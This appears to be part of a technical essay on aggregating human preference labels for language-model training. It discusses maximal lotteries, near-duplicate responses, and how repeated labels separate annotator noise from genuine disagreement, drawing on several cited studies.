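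When the allowed distance was 0.2, the ordinary Nash policy's worst-case value was about 0.03 below the best possible one, and the robust policy closed 96% of the gap. Policies trained for a distance of 0.4 were too cautious when the table could change by only 0.05 or 0.1, and did worse on average than the ordinary policy.

This method protects against errors in the pooled probabilities, but it doesn't recover a majority that the pooled probabilities hide. Ahmed and colleagues measure distance with a version of KL divergence. Changing an entry from 0.55 to 1 is a distance of −ln 0.55, or about 0.6, which is more than the largest distance they trained for. In the example of the two doses, the method would guard against annotators slightly favouring B, but it would not cover the table in which everyone prefers A.

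### Near-duplicate responses

Halpern and colleagues explain that when developers sample several responses to a prompt from a language model, the samples tend to cluster around a few substantive answers, each of which appears in many versions that differ in wording, order or length. If ten responses consist of five versions of one answer and five of another, 20 of the 45 possible pairs compare two versions of the same answer.

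Most of these pairs are probably real near-ties, because nobody cares which wording they get. Others differ in an important but easily missed detail, such as a dose, a date or the word "not". Both kinds produce labels close to 50–50, and the lottery chooses between the versions based on those labels.

Suppose a, b and c form a cycle with equal margins, and c has a correct and an incorrect version that do equally well against a and b. By composition-consistency, the version that wins the direct comparison gets all of c's probability of 1/3. If the correct version has a pooled margin of 0.10 and the developer has 100 labels on the pair, the incorrect version wins about 16% of the time. When that happens, the model would give the incorrect answer a third of the time.

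More versions make such errors more likely. Suppose c has five versions, each pair gets 100 separate labels, and the best version has a pooled margin of 0.10 over each of the others. It then beats all four in the recorded table only about half the time.

Near-duplicates can also change the probability that an answer gets in total, however close the copies are, as in the earlier example with a reworded response. Delemazure (2026), in *Independence of Approximate Clones*, proves a similar result for all voting rules that follow the majority when there are only two candidates. A version of the proof's example has 1,001 voters:

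| Voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 500 | a, b, c |
| 500 | c, b, a |
| 1 | a, c, b |

All voters except one rank a and b next to each other, so b is almost an exact copy of a. Option a beats both rivals by one vote, so the maximal lottery always picks it. If a drops out, the lottery always picks c, because c beats b by one vote, even though b should take a's place as an exact copy would. Adding voters to the two large groups makes a and b as similar as one likes without changing the result.

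The theorem establishes what can happen but not how often. Delemazure also examined rankings from Scottish local elections, figure skating competitions and small-group deliberations. The closer two candidates were to being perfect copies, the less likely removing one was to change the outcome. The study tested voting rules other than maximal lotteries, and its data were rankings, in which a person's pairwise preferences can't contradict each other. Under maximal lotteries, however, if there is a Condorcet winner, it still wins when any other option is removed, so deleting a losing near-copy doesn't change the outcome.

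Developers could merge near-duplicates before comparing responses. For reward models, Halpern and colleagues describe a gentler method that gives less weight to responses with many similar ones around them. Both approaches need a measure of similarity, and one based on wording would treat the two doses as the same answer. Merging them would simplify the table but remove the only comparison developers could use to distinguish the correct dose from the wrong one.

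### Is mixing harmless when options are nearly equal?

In the pooled table, if A and B are nearly tied, the lottery loses little by choosing the wrong one or by mixing them. Even if sampling error makes the lottery pick blue every time, annotators would pick red over blue less than 52% of the time, because blue's pooled margin against red is −1/30.

But two of the three people prefer red to blue, so by a count of people, blue loses to red by a margin of 1/3. Even when the sign is right, the lottery of 0.48, 0.48 and 0.05 loses to red by 1/7 according to people's actual preferences. The loss looks small in the pooled table because errors have reduced the margin used to measure it.

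Mixing is harmless if people are indifferent, since they are equally happy with every lottery. It is nearly harmless if choices follow the Bradley-Terry model with a common β. At β = 5, someone who picks A over B 55% of the time values A only 0.04 more on a scale from 0 to 1, so tossing a coin instead of always choosing A leaves her 0.02 worse off on average. If all her inconsistency comes from such a weak preference, a developer can ignore the near-tie.

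But the annotators who compared the two doses were inconsistent because they missed a digit that mattered to them. Suppose the correct dose is worth 1 to everyone and the wrong one 0. A coin toss then loses each person 0.5 on average, and if the estimated margin has the wrong sign, the lottery always picks the wrong dose and each person loses 1. The pooled probability is 0.55 whether annotators care little or miss a digit, so its closeness to 0.5 doesn't show that the mixture is harmless. A developer needs separate evidence that people have little at stake.

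Mixing also does harm when firm opinions are evenly split, but it may be fair to people who want different things. That justification doesn't apply to the two doses, because all the annotators wanted the same one.

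## Telling inconsistency within annotators from disagreement between them

Record a label as 1 if the annotator picks A and as 0 if she picks B. With one label per annotator, each label is 1 with probability P, the pooled probability, and its variance is P(1 − P). If p is one annotator's choice probability, this variance has two parts:

P(1 − P) = variance of p across annotators + average of p(1 − p).

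The variance of p across annotators measures disagreement between them, and is zero if they all have the same choice probability. The average of p(1 − p) measures the noise within annotators, and is zero if each annotator always gives the same answer. One label per annotator is enough to estimate the sum of these two quantities, but not to separate them.

A second, independent answer from each person reveals the division. Someone with choice probability p gives two different answers with probability 2p(1 − p). The repeat-disagreement rate r is the average of this over all annotators, so it is twice the within-annotator part. Three populations with a pooled probability of 0.5 then look quite different:

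| Population | r | Within-annotator part | Between-annotator part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone flips a coin | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Half always pick A, half always pick B | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Half pick A 80% of the time, half 20% | 0.32 | 0.16 | 0.09 |

The between-annotator part also equals the covariance between two answers from the same person. In *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) use a covariance identity to prove that repeated labels from the same annotator identify persistent disagreement, whereas anonymous single labels are compatible with a range of values for it. They tested the theory on synthetic data that match its assumptions.

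Two different annotators, drawn at random, disagree with probability 2P(1 − P). The between-annotator part is therefore half the difference between how often two people disagree with each other and how often one person disagrees with herself when asked again. To calculate it, a developer needs both rates for the same pairs of responses.

### Correcting the margins

If everyone has the same error rate e on a pair, then r = 2e(1 − e), and 1 − 2r equals (1 − 2e)². Errors multiply the margin by 1 − 2e, so

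margin without errors = recorded margin / √(1 − 2r).

For example, if P is 0.62 and r is 0.32, the recorded margin is 0.24 and the corrected one is 0.24/0.6, or 0.4. The majority share is then 0.7.

The correction affects the maximal lottery only if r differs between pairs, because dividing every margin by the same number leaves the lottery unchanged. In the cycle of Ana, Bob and Carla, for example, a 25% error rate between red and blue made the lottery uneven. Repeated questions would give an r of 0.375 for red and blue and 0 for the other pairs. The correction would then double the margin between red and blue and restore the uniform lottery.

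The correction becomes very imprecise when each person's answers are close to a coin flip. In the example of the two doses, everyone picks the correct one with probability 0.55, so r is 0.495 and the recorded margin of 0.10 is corrected to 1, as it should be. But if 100 people answer twice, the standard error of r is 0.05. The estimate of r could easily be 0.44, which gives a corrected margin of 0.29, or above 0.5, which makes 1 − 2r negative, so it has no real square root. Even with 40,000 people, the standard error of 1 − 2r would be half its true value.

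Unequal error rates are a problem at any sample size. Suppose a fixed 10% of annotators always notice the wrong digit and the other 90% never do. The pooled probability is still 0.55, but r is 0.45 and the corrected margin is only 0.32, although everyone wants the correct dose.

### What two answers leave open

Suppose 64% of people pick A with probability 0.725 and 36% pick it with probability 0.10. The pooled probability P is 0.5 and r is 0.32, the same as in the population where half pick A 80% of the time and half pick it 20% of the time. The correction leaves the margin at zero, which implies that half of people prefer A, but 64% do. A larger sample of people who answer twice wouldn't help, because P and r fully determine how often people pick A twice, B twice or each once.

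Two answers do put limits on the majority share without any assumption about error rates. For a person with choice probability p,

p − 2p(1 − p) = p(2p − 1).

Suppose an annotator picks A with probability p, independently each time she is asked. Two of her labels then differ with probability 2p(1 − p). Subtracting this from p gives p(2p − 1), which is at most 0 if she picks A no more than half the time, and at most 1 otherwise. Let P be the average of p over all annotators, and r the average probability that two labels from the same annotator differ. Then the share of annotators who usually pick A is at least P − r and, by the same argument, the share who usually pick B is at least 1 − P − r. If P = 0.5 and r = 0.32, between 18% and 82% usually pick A. If P = 0.7 and r = 0.1, at least 60% do, whereas one label per annotator would guarantee only that more than 40% do.

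A third answer from each person would distinguish the two populations whose r is 0.32. In the population where half the people pick A 80% of the time and half pick it 20% of the time, 26% answer A three times and 26% answer B three times. In the population with the hidden majority, these shares are 24.4% and 27.6%. The difference between them would reach two standard errors with about 2,100 people, each answering three times.

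In *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, Aiyer and Shao (2026) study how many answers it takes to rank options by average utility rather than by majority share. They assume that everyone follows a Bradley-Terry model with the same known β and that repeated answers are independent. If Δ is the smallest difference in average utility between two options, the number of answers needed per person on each task grows like log(1/Δ), and no method can improve on this rate. For any fixed number of answers, some populations have different rankings but cannot be distinguished using the data.

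One of their methods counts how often a person picks A in d answers. If she picks it W times, her estimated utility gap is

(H(W) − H(d − W))/β, where H(k) = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/k and H(0) = 0.

The average error of this estimate shrinks exponentially as d grows. But with two answers per person, the estimate is 1.5/β, 0 or −1.5/β, and its average is the pooled margin times a constant, so the second answer adds nothing to the ranking. In the earlier example, where 70% prefer A by 0.35 and 30% prefer B by 1, the average estimate at β = 5 wrongly favours A until each person has answered more than 40 times.

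Aiyer and Shao also have a randomised method that needs only a constant number of answers per person on average, though it occasionally needs many. Existing data contain far too few answers per person for either method. Aiyer and Shao note that the January 2024 data from Chatbot Arena contained 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, or fewer than three per user, even counting votes on different questions.

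### How consistently people repeat their choices

Researchers have seldom measured r for comparisons of model responses. Gavin Abercrombie, Verena Rieser and Dirk Hovy argued in 2023 that language researchers should report how often annotators agree with themselves, and found that few did. Ghafouri and colleagues note that this figure still can't be calculated from the more widely used RLHF datasets, because the same person rarely rates the same output twice.

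*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* is an exception. Its ten returning participants preferred the same response again in 51 of 75 comparisons, or 68%. If the other 24 were all reversals and not ties, r would be 0.32. Assuming equal error rates, the error rate would then be 20% and the true margins would be 1.67 times the recorded ones. The 68% figure has a standard error of at least five percentage points, and probably more because the 75 comparisons came from only ten people.

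These repeats also can't be used to separate noise from disagreement, because each participant judged responses to her own questions and nobody else made the same comparisons.

*Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) allows a rough comparison of inconsistency within annotators and disagreement between them, though for judgments of similarity, not preference. Annotators rated how similar two responses were on five-point scales. After a substantial delay, they saw 24 pairs again with the responses in reverse order. They gave exactly the same rating in 16 cases for overall similarity, 18 for form and 19 for meaning, and no rating moved by more than one point. Different annotators were within one point of each other in 78% of comparisons for overall similarity, 84% for form and 82% for meaning. Annotators were more consistent with themselves than with each other, which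 suggests that some of the disagreement between them is persistent, but 24 repeats are too few to estimate how much.

Annotators who remember their first answer can appear more consistent than they are. Suppose everyone flips a coin the first time. The second time, 60% remember their answer and repeat it, and the rest flip again. Then r falls from 0.5 to 0.2, and the between-annotator part appears to be 0.15. A developer would attribute 60% of the variance to disagreement between people when there is none. Waiting longer before asking again reduces this bias, but it also gives people more time to change their minds.

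The order of the responses matters too. An annotator who always clicks on the first response is consistent if the order stays the same and contradicts herself every time if the order is reversed. Randomising the order independently each time gives her an r of 0.5, the same as a coin-flipper's.

Liu and colleagues, in *How Humans Help LLMs*, propose using repeats to monitor annotators. An expert who disagrees with an annotator may simply have different tastes, whereas an annotator's own earlier answer reflects her own. On three of the four datasets they studied, even an ideal expert check would need roughly 100 to 500 comparisons per annotator. In their model, she is careful with probability η and otherwise guesses, and when careful she gives a different answer the second time with probability δ/2. The chance that her two answers agree is

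1/2 + η(1 − δ)/2.

This is 0.82 both for someone who is careful 80% of the time with δ = 0.2 and for someone who is careful 64% of the time and never changes a careful answer. Liu and colleagues assume that δ is small. If it isn't, a company that pays for consistency penalises careful people who find the responses close.

*Users as Annotators* (2025) has a similar problem when it estimates users' attentiveness from their labels, and it describes two sets of parameters that imply the same distribution for every annotation. For example, someone who pays attention half the time, picking A with probability 0.9 when attentive and choosing at random otherwise, picks A 70% of the time overall. So does a fully attentive person who picks A with probability 0.7. If attention varies independently from one occasion to the next, repeating the question doesn't distinguish these two people either.

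### Agreement between annotators

Figures for agreement between annotators are much easier to find. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) collected 5,651 comparisons of research reports, each labelled by three experts from a pool of 16. Pairs of experts agreed 71.4% of the time, and all three agreed on 57.8% of the comparisons. Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.428.

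Mistakes alone could produce these numbers. If all the experts preferred the same report in every pair, but each picked the other one by mistake 17% of the time, they would also be unanimous on about 58% of the comparisons. Experts who never make mistakes could produce the same figures if their tastes differ.

The paper treats 71.4% as a practical upper bound on the accuracy of a model trained on these labels. But a model that always predicts the majority choice can match annotators' labels more often than two annotators agree with each other. If 80% of annotators pick A, two of them agree 68% of the time, while a model that predicts A matches 80% of their labels.

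Agreement also varied by topic. Kappa was 0.503 for law and regulation and 0.476 for science and technology, but 0.371 for daily life and 0.348 for the arts. People's tastes may differ more in the arts, but harder comparisons would also lower agreement. In *What Proves You Wrong* (2026), where annotators chose between research proposals, Krippendorff's alpha, a similar measure, was only 0.238.

The repeat-disagreement rate of up to 32% from the study of personal questions can't be subtracted from the experts' disagreement rate of 28.6%, because the two studies used different people and tasks. Subtracting 32% would give a negative value for the between-annotator part, which is impossible when both rates describe the same annotators and pairs.

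*Diverging Preferences* (2024) tries to isolate meaningful disagreement by using strength of preference. It selects pairs on which annotators preferred different responses, and excludes those where everyone was indifferent or had only a slight preference. In HelpSteer2, which has three to five annotators per pair, 24% of the examples remained. But the repeated "much better" judgments in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* showed that a stated strong preference isn't necessarily stable.

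### Sorting disagreement by its cause

*Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* sorts disagreement by the type of task. When annotators count how often a name appears in a document, disagreement means someone made an error. When they classify images, they may disagree because some images are ambiguous. When they judge whether a text is sexist, their answers reflect their beliefs but, as the paper acknowledges, also contain noise. Knowing the type of task can therefore suggest which kind of disagreement to expect, but it doesn't show how much of each kind there is.

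Siththaranjan and colleagues do not distinguish inconsistency within annotators from disagreement between them, since both count as hidden context in their model. Their method estimates a distribution of scores for each response instead of a single score, which can reveal that something is missing from the data. But a wide distribution may come from people with different tastes or from one person who judges erratically.

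Ghafouri and colleagues raise the more basic objection that some labels don't reflect a preference that existed before the question. They draw on Philip Converse's 1964 finding that people asked about the same political issue months apart often gave nearly unrelated answers, which he called *non-attitudes*. Later researchers found that many people construct a preference on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind, so they choose differently when the same odds are described as "90% survival" or "10% mortality".

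Ghafouri and colleagues looked for both patterns in two datasets with ratings from 0 to 100. They matched very similar items rated by the same person and counted ratings at least 15 points apart as inconsistent. They found inconsistent ratings in 20% of 683 matches in PRISM, a dataset of people's conversations with chatbots, and in 36% of 673 matches in PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful prompts are. One person rated the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. Another rated two requests for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor at 100 and 0, although the requests differed mainly in wording.

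Among the inconsistent matches in PRISM, 44 were exact repeats. The researchers classified 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as measurement errors and one as a genuine but unsettled preference. They selected only inconsistent cases, so these counts do not measure how often annotators contradict themselves on exact repeats. Their definition of non-attitudes also depended partly on whether the content gave a plausible reason for a preference, which a greeting, for example, does not. Their finding that all inconsistencies about content without such a reason were non-attitudes therefore follows largely from the definition.

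In their analysis of harm ratings, the more inconsistent half of the annotators rated prompts as 13 points less harmful on average, and leaving out highly inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of the prompts. Errors that only shrink margins couldn't reverse a majority. The scale could explain part of the difference in ratings, because someone who rates almost everything near 100 has little room to be inconsistent. But if inconsistent annotators do tend to see prompts as less harmful, leaving them out also removes some of the support for that view.

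The correction also distorts margins when some people have no preference. Suppose 40% of people always pick A and the other 60% don't care and flip a coin. The pooled probability is 0.7, which is already A's share if each indifferent person counts as half. But r is 0.3, so the correction raises the share to 0.82, as though most of the coin-flippers preferred A.

Repeats can also miss differences in how annotators interpret a criterion. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that one annotator may take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and a third actionable. If each sticks to her own interpretation, all three are consistent, and their differences appear in the variance split as disagreement about the responses, even though clearer instructions might remove them. To detect the different interpretations, a developer would have to interview annotators or analyse how different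 groups respond to several related questions.

Ghafouri and colleagues accept that many comparisons, especially those with clear differences in quality, probably reflect stable preferences. Because full testing is expensive, they suggest repeating a small subset of questions. They argue that inattention doesn't fully explain their results, because the inconsistencies persisted among annotators who passed attention checks. They leave open whether filtering out inconsistent answers would produce better reward models.

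### Two different comparisons, or a choice among three

Developers can avoid the memory problem by asking each person two different questions. The two populations described earlier both have tables containing only entries of 0.5. In the first, half the people rank a, b, c and half rank c, b, a. In the second, half rank b, a, c and half rank c, a, b. If everyone compares a with b and b with c, people in the first population pick a over b exactly when they pick b over c, while people in the second who pick a over b never pick b over c.

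If errors on different questions are independent, a correlation like this must come from lasting differences between people rather than from each person choosing at random. But the lack of a correlation proves little, because people's tastes on the two questions may be unrelated. A habit such as favouring the longer response can also create a correlation.

According to Halpern and colleagues, two comparisons per annotator are enough to identify the full distribution of voter types under mild structural conditions. The results they survey describe preferences using a small number of features of the responses. They apply both to people who always pick the response they prefer and to people whose choices follow the Bradley-Terry model.

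Shirali and colleagues use pairs of labels from the same person to estimate how much utility gaps vary across people, which they prove standard estimation methods can't do with anonymous labels. They train a model to predict the probability that one person picks a given response in each of two comparisons. They then enter the same comparison twice. If J₁ is the predicted probability that she picks A both times and J₂ the probability that she picks A and then B, J₁ + J₂ is the pooled probability and

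J₁ − (J₁ + J₂)²

is the between-annotator part of the variance. The model thus predicts repeated answers without anyone having to repeat a question, but it may have seen no examples of repeats in training, so this prediction is an extrapolation.

Shirali and colleagues convert the result into an approximate variance of utility gaps by dividing it by the squared slope of the link function at the average gap. If half of people pick A 80% of the time and the other half pick it 20% of the time, the approximation gives 1.44, while the exact variance under the Bradley-Terry model with β = 1 is 1.92.

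A developer could also ask annotators to choose the best of three responses. Nobody would choose b in the population that always ranks it in the middle, but half would in the other population. *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (2025) proves that pairwise choices can't reveal correlations between the utilities of different responses in a probit model, where utilities follow a joint normal distribution. Halpern and colleagues report that best-of-three questions identify such a model essentially completely under suitable structural conditions.

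But one best-of-three answer per person doesn't show whether the utilities vary between people or within them. If everyone ranks a, b, c on half of all occasions and c, b, a on the other half, the expected proportions of answers are the same as in a population split evenly between people who always use one ranking and people who always use the other. Telling these cases apart still requires several answers from each person.

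### Ties, response times and annotator identifiers

An explicit tie option shows who has no preference, if people use it honestly. Saravanan and colleagues prove that letting annotators abstain identifies the share of answers that a forced choice would wrongly turn into a preference. Combined with repeated judgments, it also identifies persistent disagreement and the overall direction of preference. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, 148 (18%) of the 821 judgments left after quality checks were ties. But some annotators may choose a tie to save effort, and people may differ in how large a difference they need to report a preference.

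In *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026), twenty Malaysian participants accepted or rejected each response separately. There were 107 prompts with three responses each, and three participants judged each prompt. On 79% of the prompts, at least two responses were each acceptable to two or more of the three participants. But participants accepted 65% of the responses overall, and if each judgment had been an independent draw with that probability, about 80% of prompts would have met the same standard. The result is therefore weak evidence of a shared consensus on particular responses. Accept-or-reject questions can still show that someone who prefers A also accepts B, which a comparison between them can't. If a lottery then picks B, she still gets an answer she finds acceptable.

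Halpern and colleagues mention that the time an annotator takes may also indicate how strong her preference is. This assumes that people decide faster when the difference matters more to them. But reading time also depends on how long the responses are, and a fast answer may be careless. In the example of the two doses, people who overlook the wrong digit might answer quickly because the responses look identical.

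Any method that links several answers from one person needs annotator identifiers. *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences* (2023) simulated two annotators with strong but opposite preferences and didn't record who gave which label. As a result, large regions had a preference probability near 0.5, and a model that assumed there was only one annotator captured neither person's preferences.

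Knowing annotators' types can help identify the option with the higher average utility. Shirali and colleagues consider data in which one person of each type labels every pair, and all types are equally common. In their example with three types of reader, pooled labels slightly favour the medium summary over the short one. But when all three readers agree, they choose the short summary, which has the higher average utility, 2.7 times as often as the medium one. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the log-odds of a unanimous choice of the short summary rather than the medium one equal the sum of the three readers' utility gaps, so they have the same sign as the average gap.

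The three readers agree in only about 9% of these comparisons. Shirali and colleagues study a class of loss functions that train a policy directly. They prove that, with more than three types, any loss in this class that finds the policy with the best average utility must discard every comparison on which the readers disagree. They suggest training a separate reward model for each type and averaging the rewards, which uses all the labels but requires more training and storage.
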